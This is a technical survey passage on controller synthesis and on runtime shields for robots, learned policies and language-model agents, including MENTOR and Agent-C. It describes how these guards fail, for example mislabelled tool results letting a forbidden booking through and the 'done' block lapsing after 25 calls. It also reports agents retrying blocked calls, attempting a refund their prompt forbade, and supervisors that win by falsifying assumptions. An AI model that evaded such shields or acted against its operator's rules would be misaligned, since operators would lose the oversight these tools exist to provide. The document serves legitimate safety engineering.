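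Dominance can also distinguish between strategies that have the same probability of success. In another of Faella's games, the controller must return to a certain state infinitely often. Each time it is there, it can give up or try again. If it tries again, the environment may or may not let it return. Against a random environment, every strategy succeeds with probability zero, so by that measure giving up is as good as trying again. But trying again dominates giving up, because it succeeds if the environment always lets the controller return.

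Dominance often leaves several strategies, and probabilities can help to choose among them. Faella suggests using a strategy that forces success wherever it can and maximizes the probability of success elsewhere. Such a strategy still guarantees success in winning states. In losing states, the controller's chances depend on whether the probabilities are right, and an engineer who has never measured how often the door opens may have no good reason to assume that it opens half the time.

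### Regret

A strategy's regret in a given situation is the difference between its result and the best result any strategy could have achieved there. A regret-minimizing controller chooses the strategy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the robot can get inside through a long corridor in 10 steps or through the door in 2. If it tries the door and finds it jammed, it has to come back and take the corridor, for a total of 14 steps.

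| Choice | Steps if the door works | Steps if it is jammed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Door first | 2 | 14 | 4 |

A worst-case controller chooses the corridor because its worst case is 10 steps, compared with 14 for the door. A regret-minimizing controller tries the door first, giving up the guarantee of arriving within 10 steps, because the door could take at most 4 steps more than the best choice in hindsight, while the corridor could take 8 more.

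When the only outcomes are success and failure, regret is much less informative. A dominant strategy has no regret, which is why Damm and Finkbeiner call the idea "remorsefree" dominance. In their example, an input signal can reset a module before it finishes a computation. The module should finish as quickly as possible, but its regret is zero if the resets come too often for any strategy to succeed. When no dominant strategy exists, every strategy fails in some situation where another would have succeeded. All strategies then have the same maximum regret, so minimizing it gives no more guidance than ordinary synthesis does in a losing state.

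### Handing control to a human

In a plane or a car, the controller may be able to call on a human operator when it cannot guarantee success. Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014) combine an automatic controller, a human operator and an advisory controller that decides when the human should take over. The human needs enough warning to respond, but should not have to intervene unnecessarily.

As Bloem and colleagues explain, the method computes a counterstrategy that may allow several moves in each state. At runtime, it checks whether the environment's moves match this counterstrategy. If they do, it alerts the human while the system is still at least a set number of steps from a state where it could fail. Otherwise, the environment is not exploiting its advantage and no alarm is needed.

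Sometimes there is no time for a warning, for example when a robot starts at T and must never be inside while the door is open. In the patrol task, it is hard to tell a slow door from one that will never open. A closed door matches the counterstrategy in both cases, so the engineer has to decide how long the robot should wait before it calls for help.

After the handover, the engineer can no longer guarantee that the system satisfies the specification by itself. The result depends on whether the human responds in time and does the right thing, and the synthesis algorithm cannot prove either. If the human has only the same information and controls as the automatic controller, an environment that keeps following the counterstrategy will defeat the human too. The human can guarantee success only with something the model leaves out, such as a key to the door.

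## Robots run by synthesized controllers

The door robot has only three positions, and its controller moves it by setting an output. A real robot moves through continuous space and depends on motors, cameras and software, any of which can fail. To use synthesis, engineers turn the physical task into a finite game, synthesize a controller for it, and use ordinary control software to carry out its choices.

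Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas applied GR(1) synthesis to mobile robots in 2007. Their controllers moved a robot between the regions of a map and reacted to what its sensors detected. In 2016, a team that included Kress-Gazit and David Conner synthesized high-level behavior, including reactions to failed actions, for Atlas, a human-sized humanoid robot.

### From a workspace to a finite game

*Synthesis for Robots* (Kress-Gazit, Lahijanian and Raman, 2018) explains the method with a robot that delivers mail. The floor plan has seven regions: a mail room, four offices, a lounge and a hallway. Each region has a proposition that is true when the robot is there. Perception software reduces the data from cameras and range finders to further propositions, such as "person detected". The controller receives only these propositions, so a game with finitely many states can represent the task.

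A grounding function ties each proposition to the physical world. Meng and Kress-Gazit ground "the cup is on table 2" as the set of all physical states in which the cup's position lies within that table's boundaries. At runtime, the robot applies the function in reverse, measuring where everything is and working out which propositions are true.

The controller's outputs are skills, such as driving to another region or picking up a cup. Each skill has preconditions, which must hold when it starts, and postconditions, which should hold when it ends, and it may pass through intermediate states. The robot's position, which was an output in the door example, is an input here because the controller only chooses which skill to start, and the environment determines where the robot ends up. The specification assumes that every skill produces its postconditions, so a robot that drives into the wrong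 region violates an assumption, just as an obstacle does if it moves when it should stay still.

Low-level controllers carry out the skills, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe three ways to build them. For a robot that can move in any direction, the engineer can divide the floor into cells and compute a vector field for each that drives the robot from any point in the cell to a chosen neighboring cell. For robots with more complicated dynamics, the engineer can use motion primitives. A primitive must keep the robot inside the primitive's domain and bring it to a goal set in finite time, and a second primitive can follow if its domain contains the first one's goal set. The third option is to let a motion planner search for a path whenever the controller needs one. This takes the least preparation, but the guarantees are weaker because the planner may find no physical path for a move that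 the game allows.

A reactive robot's low-level controllers must also be able to switch to a new movement before the current one is complete. If someone steps into the hallway while the robot is on its way there, the synthesized controller may have to start a different skill at once.

Engineers often call synthesized controllers "correct by construction". Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that this means correct relative to the model, and that a robot can still fail. Suppose the mail robot must not enter an office when it detects a person there. If its camera misses someone, the robot may drive in without violating its specification.

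### Adding a skill when an assumption fails

Meng and Kress-Gazit explain their recovery method with a robot that has to drive from an assembly area to a loading area. An aisle and a walkway connect the two. An obstacle stands in the walkway, and the specification assumes that it stays there. The robot must never be in the same region as the obstacle, and its only skill for the trip goes through the aisle. Before the robot leaves the assembly area, the obstacle moves into the aisle. The method responds in four steps:

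1. A monitor detects the violation. After each step, it checks the old inputs, the active skill and the new inputs against every safety assumption.
2. The method relaxes the violated assumption from G ψ to G(ψ ∨ r), where r describes the transition that has just occurred.
3. It tries to synthesize a new controller that starts from the current state and continues with the current goal. This fails because the only available skill leads into the obstacle.
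4. It searches for new skills that make the specification realizable, and finds one that goes through the walkway, which is now empty.

For this kind of violation, r gives the value of every proposition. The relaxed assumption therefore allows the obstacle to enter the aisle only when the robot is in the assembly area and has started the same skill. If the obstacle moves again, the monitor reports another violation and the process starts over. The method keeps its assumptions nearly as strong as before, but it needs frequent repairs.

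The search in step 4 randomly changes existing skills. It changes where one step of a skill starts or ends, so that the robot can get from a state where it cannot complete its task to one where it can. An earlier version of the search could return a skill that leads from the assembly area to either the aisle or the walkway, with no control over which. Meng and Kress-Gazit changed the search to remove the old route, and it now finds the right skill in one iteration. The method then discards any new skills that the task does not need, and a motion planner implements the rest. If the planner cannot implement a skill, the search excludes it and continues.

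The aisle is only an illustration. For the physical test, Meng and Kress-Gazit used a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a small mock factory with five floor regions and five table regions. The robot had to bring a cup to a loading table when the cup was empty and to an assembly table when it was full. It started with eight skills and could move a block out of its way, but not a cone or a stone. The specification assumed that the cone and the stone never moved, and that the cup would be filled only at the loading table and emptied only at the assembly table. Three events during one run violated these assumptions.

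| Violation | New skills | Search for skills | Relaxation and new synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stone moves to the table where the robot was going to put the block | Put the block where the stone used to be | 16 s | 1.5 s |
| The cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it to the assembly table | Two moves back to the loading area | 10.7 s | 1.8 s |
| The cone moves into the middle of the robot's usual route | Three moves along other routes | 95 s | 3.1 s |

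The robot recovered each time. The search is random, so its results vary between runs. In the second case, a single move would have been enough, and another run found it in 38 seconds. After the third violation, the robot's new route back to the loading area went through the region the cone had just left, so moving the cone back would have broken the assumptions again.

These times are acceptable for a robot that can stand still while it waits, but not for one in traffic or in the air. The new controller also starts from the state recorded at the violation, so it may no longer fit the actual state if something else moves during a 95-second search.

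Meng and Kress-Gazit name two kinds of violation that their method cannot repair. The first is caused by a faulty low-level controller, which new symbolic skills do not fix. The second happens when the obstacle enters the aisle while the robot is already there, so the robot has broken its safety rule before it can respond.

In papers from 2014 and 2018, Wong, Ehlers and Kress-Gazit described a different method, which first synthesizes a controller that tolerates temporary violations of the assumptions, if one exists. When the robot observes new behavior at runtime, the method relaxes the assumptions to allow it, much as above. But if the specification then becomes unrealizable, it prompts the user for another assumption. In the aisle example, the user would have to assume that the obstacle is out of the aisle infinitely often. The robot then waits until the aisle is clear and drives through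 it.

The better approach depends on the obstacle. If it is a person walking past, waiting may be quicker than searching for a new skill. If it is a pallet that nobody intends to move, the new assumption is false and the robot waits forever. No monitor can detect this mistake, because the new assumption is a liveness property. A detour works in both cases, if one exists and the robot can physically take it.

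### Language models that propose skills

The random search scales badly. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a language model and uses synthesis to check the model's proposals. The language model first translates the propositions, their groundings and the current controller into plain English. It then receives this description along with the task, the existing skills and the violation, and proposes new skills in a fixed format. A program checks the format, adds the skills to the relaxed specification and tests whether the result is realizable. If it is, the repair has the same guarantee as one from the formal search.

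If the specification is still unrealizable, a counterstrategy exists, and a program condenses it into a short explanation for the language model. States in which the robot has no legal move show which safety rule a new skill breaks. If the robot can get trapped in a set of states where it never reaches one of its goals, those states show which goal is out of reach. In the example of the cup that became empty on the way, the model once proposed driving through the region with the cone, and the feedback included the rule against this.

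Meng and colleagues tested INPROVF on 12 violations, three in each of four settings. The first two settings were the Stretch factory, with 29 input propositions, and a larger version of it with 71. In the other two, a robot did laundry in an apartment and a swarm of robots patrolled an emergency room. The language model was OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, which is now far behind the best models. The team ran INPROVF three times on each violation, with a limit of 3,000 seconds and five rounds of feedback.

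| Method | Successful runs, of 36 |
|---|---|
| INPROVF | 35 (97%) |
| Without feedback from the counterstrategy | 26 (72%) |
| Without the translation into English | 20 (56%) |

In the original factory, INPROVF took 92 seconds on average and the formal search took 144. In the three larger settings, the formal search never finished within the time limit. Without a limit, it ran for more than five hours on one violation before it ran out of memory and crashed. INPROVF failed only once, in one of its three runs on a laundry task with a broken folding table.

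The 92 seconds do not include the translation into English, which takes another 82 seconds in the factory. Including it would make the first repair there slower than the formal search. But the translation can be done before the robot starts and reused for later repairs in the same setting. Meng and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair, because the language model ran on GPUs with heavily optimized software, while the formal search was unoptimized and ran on a CPU. That matters for the small difference in the original factory, but it probably does not explain why the formal search failed in every larger setting.

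INPROVF still depends on the realizability check. Synthesizing the original controller took 2 seconds in the factory and 90 seconds in the larger version, so checking proposals is also likely to become slow as settings grow. The check shows only that the new skills would be enough if the robot could perform them. The earlier method uses a motion planner to test whether it can, but INPROVF's verification has no equivalent step, so a robot would need one before relying on the repair.

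### Planning for skills that fail

Both recovery methods change the specification after something goes wrong. *Realizability Is Not Enough*, by David Conner and colleagues, instead includes failure as a possible outcome in the game from the start. Their software synthesizes supervisors that choose which of a robot's capabilities to activate next. A capability may be a motion planner, a gripper routine or just a log message. The supervisor activates one capability in each step, and in the next step the environment returns its outcome, such as "completed" or "failure". A step lasts as long as the capability needs, so the game doesn't model how much time passes.

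An adversarial environment can report failure every time, which makes any task that needs a success unrealizable. The specification therefore has to handle retries, and Conner and colleagues compare two ways to do so.

The first, which they call Fair-Outcome, adds an assumption about the environment. Suppose the door robot has a capability called "cross" that can fail. The assumption is

GF(cross → X completed).

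The assumption is meant to require that the robot eventually succeeds if it keeps trying to cross. But the implication is also true in any step in which the robot is not trying. If the supervisor has to log each failure before it tries again, the logging steps satisfy the assumption, so the environment can make every attempt fail.

A natural solution is to remember unfinished attempts. A variable called "pending" becomes true when the robot tries to cross, and it stays true until a crossing succeeds. The assumption becomes

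GF(pending → X completed),

which the logging steps no longer satisfy. But now the supervisor can cheat. It tries to cross, fails, and never tries again. "Pending" then stays true forever, and the environment cannot report a successful crossing because the robot is not attempting one. The assumption is false, so the supervisor no longer has to reach its goal. The robot standing in the doorway won in much the same way.

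The second approach, System-Goal, adds no assumption about the environment and weakens the guarantee instead:

GF(goal ∨ (cross ∧ X ¬completed)).

The supervisor must either reach its goal or have an attempt fail, infinitely often. If only finitely many attempts fail, it has to reach the goal. If attempts keep failing forever, it satisfies the guarantee without reaching the goal, even if a different capability would have worked. The guarantee is modest, but the supervisor can't satisfy it by stopping its attempts before it reaches the goal, because failures then stop too.

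### Six comparisons

Conner and colleagues tested both approaches, with and without the "pending" memory, in six comparisons across four domains: a coffee maker with and without failures, a puzzle in which a farmer takes a wolf, a goat and some corn across two rivers, a simulated food-delivery robot with and without containers to open, and a quadcopter. They also compared a one-hot encoding, which has a separate Boolean variable for each capability, with an enumerated encoding, which stores the number of the active capability in binary. The quadcopter's 51 capabilities need 51 variables in the one-hot encoding and 6 in the enumerated one.

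| Task | System-Goal | System-Goal with memory | Fair-Outcome | Fair-Outcome with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker, both versions | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| Two rivers | Controller | Controller | Unrealizable | Controller |
| Delivery | Controller | Controller | Unrealizable | Goal can become unreachable |
| Delivery with containers | Controller | Controller (enumerated only) | Unrealizable (enumerated only) | Goal can become unreachable (enumerated only) |
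| Quadcopter | Controller | Controller | Controller | Goal can become unreachable |

"Enumerated only" means that no one-hot run finished within ten hours. Only System-Goal without memory gave an executable controller under both encodings in all six comparisons. Fair-Outcome without memory failed on the rivers and the deliveries because of the logging steps. It worked for the quadcopter because a controlled abort also counts as reaching the goal in that task, so the supervisor does not need a failed capability to succeed later.

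The encoding made little difference to whether synthesis succeeded, but it could make a large difference to how long it took. These are the times for checking realizability with System-Goal and no memory:

| Task | One-hot | Enumerated |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker without failures | 0.08 ms | 0.05 ms |
| Coffee maker with failures | 2.1 ms | 0.06 ms |
| Two rivers | 54 ms | 91 ms |
| Delivery | 449 s | 149 s |
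| Delivery with containers | 25,842 s | 235 s |
| Quadcopter | 19.7 s | 9.3 s |

The enumerated encoding was faster in five of the six comparisons. The largest difference, more than seven hours against four minutes, comes from a single run of each encoding and may be misleading. In a separate test of the enumerated version of that task, changing only the order in which the specification declared its variables made the slowest run take 99 times as long as the fastest. The order matters because it affects the size of the tool's binary decision diagrams.

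### Auditing the finished controller

Synthesis reported no problem in the cases where the goal became unreachable. The specifications were realizable, and the tool correctly returned winning strategies. In one of the delivery controllers, three states form a cycle with no exit. In this cycle, the supervisor repeatedly activates the capability for putting down an item and never moves the robot again. A failed move is still pending, so the assumption about moves is false and the supervisor wins without delivering anything.

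For the delivery task without containers, Conner and colleagues synthesized 44 controllers with Fair-Outcome and memory, using two encodings and 22 variable orders. All 44 had cycles of this kind, and one had twelve. The time and memory used in synthesis were not clear signs of the problem. Compared with System-Goal, peak memory use differed by at most 6%, and checking realizability took 1.4 to 2 times as long.

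They also tried adding a guarantee that the supervisor must keep retrying pending capabilities. This changed nothing in the delivery controller they tested, because a supervisor that has made an assumption false no longer has to meet the new guarantee either.

The audit therefore examines the finished controller instead of the specification. A controller is a finite graph, with an arrow from each state for each outcome the environment can report there. The audit has two parts:

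1. It explores every reachable state and checks that the supervisor activates at most one capability at a time, that each activation leads to exactly one outcome, and that no state is a dead end.
2. It groups the states into strongly connected components, which are sets of states that can all reach each other. It looks for components that contain both a cycle and a goal state, then works backwards to find every component that can reach one of these. Any other component that contains a cycle is a trap.

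Conner and colleagues prove that, in a controller without dead ends, a trap exists exactly when some reachable state has no path to a component with a goal and a cycle. Every arrow from such a state leads to a state that also has no such path. There are finitely many of these states, so the run must eventually repeat one, which creates a cycle.

If the door robot's goal is O but it stands at T forever, the audit reports a trap, because the blocking assumption keeps the door closed and the only arrow from T-closed leads back to itself. A robot waiting at I passes the audit, because the door may open, and then an arrow leads to O.

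The number of graph operations grows linearly with the size of the controller, and the slowest audit in the main experiments took 75 milliseconds. Synthesis can take far longer and still produce a controller that the audit rejects. For the quadcopter with Fair-Outcome and memory, checking realizability took 9.4 hours with the one-hot encoding and 16.6 hours, on a faster computer, with the enumerated encoding, and both controllers had traps.

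A controller that passes the audit always has a path to its goal, but the environment may never let it follow that path. For example, a supervisor can pass even if every attempt fails and it retries forever. Cooperative synthesis ensures that the environment can still satisfy its assumptions, but the audit does not check this. The result also applies only to the controller tested, and synthesis with a different variable order may produce one that fails.

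Every controller with a trap came from a specification that failed the well-separation test, but so did several controllers that passed the audit. For example, the controller for the extended coffee maker with Fair-Outcome and memory brews coffee without problems. Rejecting every specification that fails the test would discard such controllers, so the software blocks only controllers that fail the audit.

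### Quadcopter flights

The last test was on PiHawk, a quadcopter that had to fly through four gates in an indoor arena and return. Its supervisor requested a trajectory for each of the five legs, combined them into a plan and asked a human operator to approve it. It then took the vehicle through arming, takeoff, flight, landing and disarming. Conner and colleagues synthesized a System-Goal supervisor with each encoding, which took less than 15 seconds on a fast workstation. Before the flights, they forced capabilities to fail in simulation and confirmed that the supervisors responded as the audited controllers prescribed.

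PiHawk made more than a dozen flights, and both supervisors completed the mission under normal conditions. In several flights, the tracking system briefly lost PiHawk's position, and the onboard software aborted the trajectory and reported a failure. Each time, the supervisor logged the failure, then landed and disarmed the quadcopter. Conner and colleagues did not systematically record how many flights each supervisor made or how those flights ended, so the results show that the approach can work on hardware but not how reliable it is.

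The audit provides little evidence about whether a mission will succeed, because the quadcopter can meet the audit's goal by aborting. The guarantee from synthesis also applies only after the onboard software reports an outcome. If tracking becomes inaccurate without failing completely and the software still reports success, the supervisor will respond as designed to a false report.

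## Synthesized shields for learned policies and language-model agents

Conner and colleagues could synthesize the whole supervisor for their quadcopter because they could describe its task with 51 capabilities and their outcomes. Nobody can write a comparable specification for an agent that handles customer requests or drives through traffic. Such agents get most of their behavior from training. A learned policy, for example, comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its choices to earn a higher numerical reward. But an engineer can often name a few things the agent must never do, or must do before it finishes. If these rules are realizable, synthesis can turn them into a shield, which blocks or corrects actions that would break them. The shield doesn't depend on the agent's inner workings, so the engineer can change the rules without retraining the agent.

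*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) traces shields to a 2015 paper by Bloem and colleagues, who built them from safety games. In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning.

### Blocking moves that leave the winning region

Suppose the door robot follows a learned policy in the earlier safety game, where it must never be inside while the door is open. The winning region consists of O-open, O-closed and I-closed. The shield allows every move that stays in this region and blocks the rest:

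| Robot at | Door in this step | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | open | Stay | Cross to I |
| O | closed | Stay | – |
| I | open | Cross to O | Stay, go to T |
| I | closed | Stay | Go to T |

The last row shows why the shield needs the game. Going to T behind a closed door breaks no rule in that step, so checking only the current step would allow it, even though T-closed is a losing state.

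Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent's choice of action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield replaces the agent's choice if it isn't allowed. For instance, if the door is open and the robot is at I, a post-shield would replace "stay" with "cross to O".

A shield that ignores the agent and always plays a winning strategy is correct, but it makes the agent useless. Cano Córdoba therefore also requires a shield to interfere as little as possible. Whatever agent it protects, it should intervene only in situations where every other correct shield would too. The thesis proves that the shield built from the winning region meets this standard. Every blocked action leads to a state from which the environment can force a violation, so any correct shield has to block it. After an allowed action, a winning strategy still exists, so the shield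 can wait and intervene later if necessary.

If the engineer knows the probabilities of the environment's moves, a shield can tolerate some risk. It allows an action if the best achievable chance of staying safe after that action is at least a fraction λ of the best chance any action offers in that state. If λ is 0.9 and the best action offers a 90% chance of staying safe, the shield allows any action that offers at least an 81% chance.

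### Requirements that no single step can break

The shield in the table never makes the robot do anything useful, so a robot at O can stay there forever. To make the robot patrol, the shield has to enforce a liveness property, and the idea of interfering as little as possible then no longer works.

Cano Córdoba gives an example in which many correct shields exist but none interferes least. An agent can choose action a or action b in each step and must choose a at least once. If the agent keeps choosing b, a correct shield has to step in at some point. If it does so in step 10, it interferes unnecessarily with an agent that was going to choose a in step 11. A shield that waits until step 20 leaves that agent alone but interferes unnecessarily with one that was going to choose a in step 21.

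Strategy templates offer a way around this problem. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck introduced them in 2023 as a compact description of infinitely many winning strategies. A template puts up to three kinds of local condition on the controller's moves:

- The controller must never make an **unsafe** move.
- It may make a **co-live** move only finitely often.
- If the controller keeps returning to states where the moves of a **live group** start, it must make at least one of them infinitely often, just as the environment had to under Nayak's assumptions.

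Suppose a fair coin decides at each step whether the door is open, and the robot has to patrol between O and I. Three live groups are enough: crossing from O to I when the door is open, crossing from I to O when the door is open, and stepping from T to I. The robot may loiter at T or let the door open and close many times, but not forever. If the task were instead to settle inside for good, crossing from I to O would be a co-live move.

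### Steering a learned policy towards its goals

Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, use these templates to shield learned policies that choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Their shields, called STARs, adjust the probabilities in each step:

1. An unsafe action gets probability 0.
2. A co-live action loses γ for each time the agent has already taken it.
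3. An action in a live group gains γ for each visit to the group's starting states since the agent last used the group.
4. The shield rescales the results so that they add up to 1, removes every action at or below a small threshold θ, and rescales again.

The engineer sets the enforcement parameter γ and can change it while the agent is running. Suppose the robot's policy has learned that staying inside earns more reward, so that at I with the door open it stays with probability 0.9 and crosses with probability 0.1. With θ = 0.05, the chance of crossing grows as follows:

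| Open doors ignored so far | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 55% | 92% |
| 17 | 67% | 100% |
| 170 | 100% | 100% |

The threshold makes the robot certain to cross after a limited number of open doors, and its chance of crossing then starts again at 10%. Without the threshold, that chance would approach 100% but never reach it.

The engineer can also choose how the template treats random outcomes. If it treats them as an adversary's moves, the shielded policy satisfies its specification on every run that starts in the winning region. If it keeps them random, the policy succeeds with probability one. For the patrol, only the second version works without an assumption about the door. Both versions require only a graph of which outcomes are possible, not their probabilities.

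Anand and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed number of steps, the engineer can choose γ and θ to make the shield so weak that every sequence of events from which success is still possible remains almost as likely as without the shield. Because templates are easy to combine, the shield can take on new goals at runtime and adapt when an action becomes unavailable, for example after a motor fails.

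In many settings, the agent would eventually reach its goals even without a shield. If every action always has a positive probability and the agent can get from any state to any other, it reaches every state infinitely often with probability one. Anand and colleagues point this out but add that such visits are extremely rare in practice, so their shield mainly makes them more frequent.

They tested this on 383 randomly generated grids, with sides of 5 to 13 cells. A simulated robot followed a policy trained to collect reward and also had to keep visiting a goal region. Over 100,000 steps, the shielded robot visited the goal region much more often than a robot that earned a similar average reward but whose policy they had only made more random. A higher γ led to more visits and less reward, especially where the goal was far from the reward. They did not compare STARs with earlier shields because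 the closest tools were not available. In a second test, a simulated lunar lander had been trained only to touch down safely, and the shield had to make it land on a marked pad. They provide recordings of this test but no success rates.

### From a travel manual to a game

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, adapt strategy templates to language-model agents that work through tools. Such an agent acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests like "book a flight from Toronto to Chicago in economy class", and other software carries them out. It ends its work with a special call named "done". The rules come from a manual written for human employees. In the paper's main example, the manual for business trips includes three rules:

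- **P1:** Check the distance before any booking.
- **P2:** Do not book flights for distances under 500 km.
- **P3:** Book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available.

A language model translates the manual into LTLf, since the agent's work ends at some point. Leaving out the route, P1 becomes

¬(train ∨ flight) W checked,

where W is "weak until", which works like U but does not require the distance check ever to happen. P2 becomes G(short → G ¬flight), where "short" means that a check has returned less than 500 km. An agent could satisfy both by doing nothing, so the specification also contains a duty, F(train booked ∨ flight booked), which only a confirmed booking fulfills. Each proposition refers to one particular route, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

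The next step turns these formulas into a game. The agent chooses a tool call, and the environment chooses what the tool returns. Each game state records what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. A strategy template then marks the unsafe calls in each state, as well as the "progressing" calls that help to fulfill an open duty:

| Situation | Unsafe calls | Progressing call |
|---|---|---|
| Distance not checked | Any booking, done | Check the distance |
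| Less than 500 km | Book a flight, done | Book a train |
| 500 km or more | Done | Book a flight |
| Booking confirmed | – | Done |

P3 is missing from this game because it concerns an argument of the call, the travel class. Arguments can be arbitrary strings or numbers, so their values can't all be listed as game moves. MENTOR instead checks arguments with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about numbers and strings can be true. If a value is forbidden, the solver also looks for a permitted one.

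In the example, a user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason.

| Step | Agent's call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Blocked, with advice to check the distance first |
| 2 | Another booking | Blocked for the same reason |
| 3 | Check the distance | Allowed; the tool returns 700 km |
| 4 | Book a business-class flight | Blocked, with advice to book economy |
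| 5 | Book an economy flight | Allowed; the booking succeeds |

Anand and colleagues define a call as safe if there is still some way to finish the task in compliance with the manual. This standard is weaker than the door robot's, which required the shield to be able to guarantee success. The stronger standard could hardly be met here because, in the worst case, a booking tool could fail every time, as could the capabilities of Conner and colleagues' robots. The shield can keep an agent from giving up early, but completing the task still depends on the tools working.

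### Two ways to deliver the advice

MENTOR can send its decisions to the agent as text. When this "prompt shield" blocks a call, the agent receives the rule it would have broken and a suggested call it may make instead. After an allowed call, the agent receives a reminder of any open duties.

If MENTOR can access the model's probabilities for each token (the short pieces of text a language model produces one at a time), it can also use a "token shield", which works much like STARs. The token shield gives probability 0 to tokens that can only lead to unsafe calls and raises the probability of those that continue a progressing call. It cannot forbid a beginning that safe and unsafe calls share, such as the word "book" when booking a train is unsafe but booking a flight is safe. The shield handles each argument separately, so the agent may still produce a forbidden combination of arguments.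 MENTOR therefore checks the finished call again.

The token shield can help models that do not follow the prompt shield's instructions. In one test, Llama 3.1, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, had to treat a patient who had low magnesium. The rules required it to check the food inventory before giving the patient anything to eat. The prompt shield blocked its attempt to hand over milk and returned an instruction to check the inventory, but the model repeated the blocked call and tried others until the run ended. With the token shield, it checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

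### How much MENTOR helped

Anand and colleagues ran each agent five times on each task and counted the tasks on which all five runs succeeded. This measure is demanding, but it suits companies that need consistent behavior. The table shows selected results. The bank tasks come from the AgentOrca benchmark, and the other tasks come from the MANTRA benchmark.

| Agent | Tasks | No shield | Prompt shield | Token shield |
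|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Bank (51) | 0% | 76% | 43% |
| Qwen3 | Bank (51) | 37% | 80% | 63% |
| Qwen3.6 | Bank (51) | 82% | 90% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Operations (47) | 62% | 77% | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Retail (57) | 21% | 40% | – |
| Haiku 4.5 | Operations (47) | 64% | 72% | – |
| Haiku 4.5 | Retail (57) | 23% | 26% | – |

The prompt shield helped Llama 3.1 most, raising its result on the bank tasks from 0% to 76%. Haiku 4.5 gained three points on the retail tasks, which is less than the standard error of six points. On the bank tasks, agents that did better without a shield gained less from having one. All the agents were small or inexpensive models, so the results are little evidence of how much a shield would help the best current models.

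On a set of 43 patient-care tasks, the prompt shield raised the share that GPT-5.4 mini solved in all five runs from 49% to 63%, but lowered the share it solved at least once from 95% to 86%. Four other agents with the prompt shield also solved exactly 86% at least once. Errors in the rules or in the interpretation of tool results could explain this shared limit, because the shield would then block the correct solution to a few tasks in every run. Such errors cannot be the whole explanation, since two agents reached 91% with the token shield.

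The size of the gains is also uncertain because the paper gives different results for the same agents without a shield. Qwen3 without a shield passed 45% of the operations tasks in the main results but 28% in a later comparison. It passed 64% with the prompt shield in that comparison, so the shield added either 19 or 36 points.

Earlier guards for language-model agents often block a call without offering an alternative, and agents then get stuck. AgentSpec blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, but in 5 of those runs the agent never booked any flight. DynaGuard, which uses a second language model as a judge, once blocked 50 calls in a row because it had misread the manual. MENTOR usually did better than both. One exception was with Qwen3.6 on 43 of the operations tasks, where AgentSpec passed 77% and MENTOR 70%, a difference within the margin of error.

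Checking arguments also matters for scoring, because another benchmark, SOP-Bench, ignores the arguments of tool calls when it decides whether a run was correct. In its patient-intake tasks, 68% of the Qwen3 runs counted as successful without a shield had registered a patient with data that did not match earlier lookup results, compared with none of those with the prompt shield.

### When a language model writes the rules

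The template and the solver apply the specification exactly as written, but MENTOR uses language models for two other steps, and an error in either can make the shield enforce the wrong thing.

The first step is to translate the manual into formulas. One language model writes them, and another invents sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. A program checks these labels against the results of evaluating the formulas on the same runs. The two models revise their work until the labels and results match or they reach a round limit, and a third model settles any remaining disagreements. Agreement is some evidence that the translation is right, but both models read the same manual and may misunderstand an ambiguous rule in the same way. The quality of the translating model matters a great deal. Qwen3 passed 64% of the operations tasks in all three runs with a specification written by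 Claude Opus 5, but only 34% with one written by Qwen3.8.

In the second step, which happens while the agent is working, a "labeler" model turns the user's request and any free-text tool results into the propositions that the formulas use. Suppose the distance tool returns "about 280 miles", which is 450 km, and the labeler classifies this as 500 km or more. The shield then lets the agent book a flight that P2 forbids, even though every later step is correct. Similarly, if the labeler wrongly labels a polite request as urgent, the shield lets the agent book business class.

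A shield with a bad labeler can be worse than no shield. Without a shield, Qwen3 passed 33% of the patient-care tasks in all five runs. With the prompt shield and an untuned Qwen3 as the labeler, it passed only 5%, even though this test required only three successful runs per task. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, it passed 80%. On the retail tasks, the choice of labeler made little difference. A good labeler can be small or inexpensive. GPT-4.1 cost about one US cent or less per task, and a model with 4 billion parameters did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 mini after Anand and colleagues trained it on GPT-4.1's labels.

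Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, argue that a guardrail remains probabilistic if a language model writes or applies its rules. That is true of MENTOR as a whole, but errors in its specification and errors in its labels call for different precautions. The specification stays the same for every task, so a person can review it before use. The labels are new in every run, so an engineer can only estimate their error rate or, wherever possible, replace free text with structured tool results.

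MENTOR has two further gaps. It checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop an agent from telling a customer something false. It also stops blocking "done" after a set number of calls (25 on the MANTRA tasks), so an agent can then finish with duties still open.

### Monitoring the run so far

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which also uses temporal rules and an SMT solver but monitors the agent at runtime instead of solving a game. Developers write rules about the sequence of tool calls, such as "before showing an order, look up the user's ID, and make sure that the order belongs to that user". As the model writes a tool call, Agent-C checks whether adding it to the run so far would break a rule. If it would, Agent-C goes back and has the model generate a different one. With open models it can redo a single argument, but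 with closed models it has to resample the whole call.

The rules can also refer to a company's database. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to comply, even though its prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. With Agent-C, the model declined and passed the case to a human.

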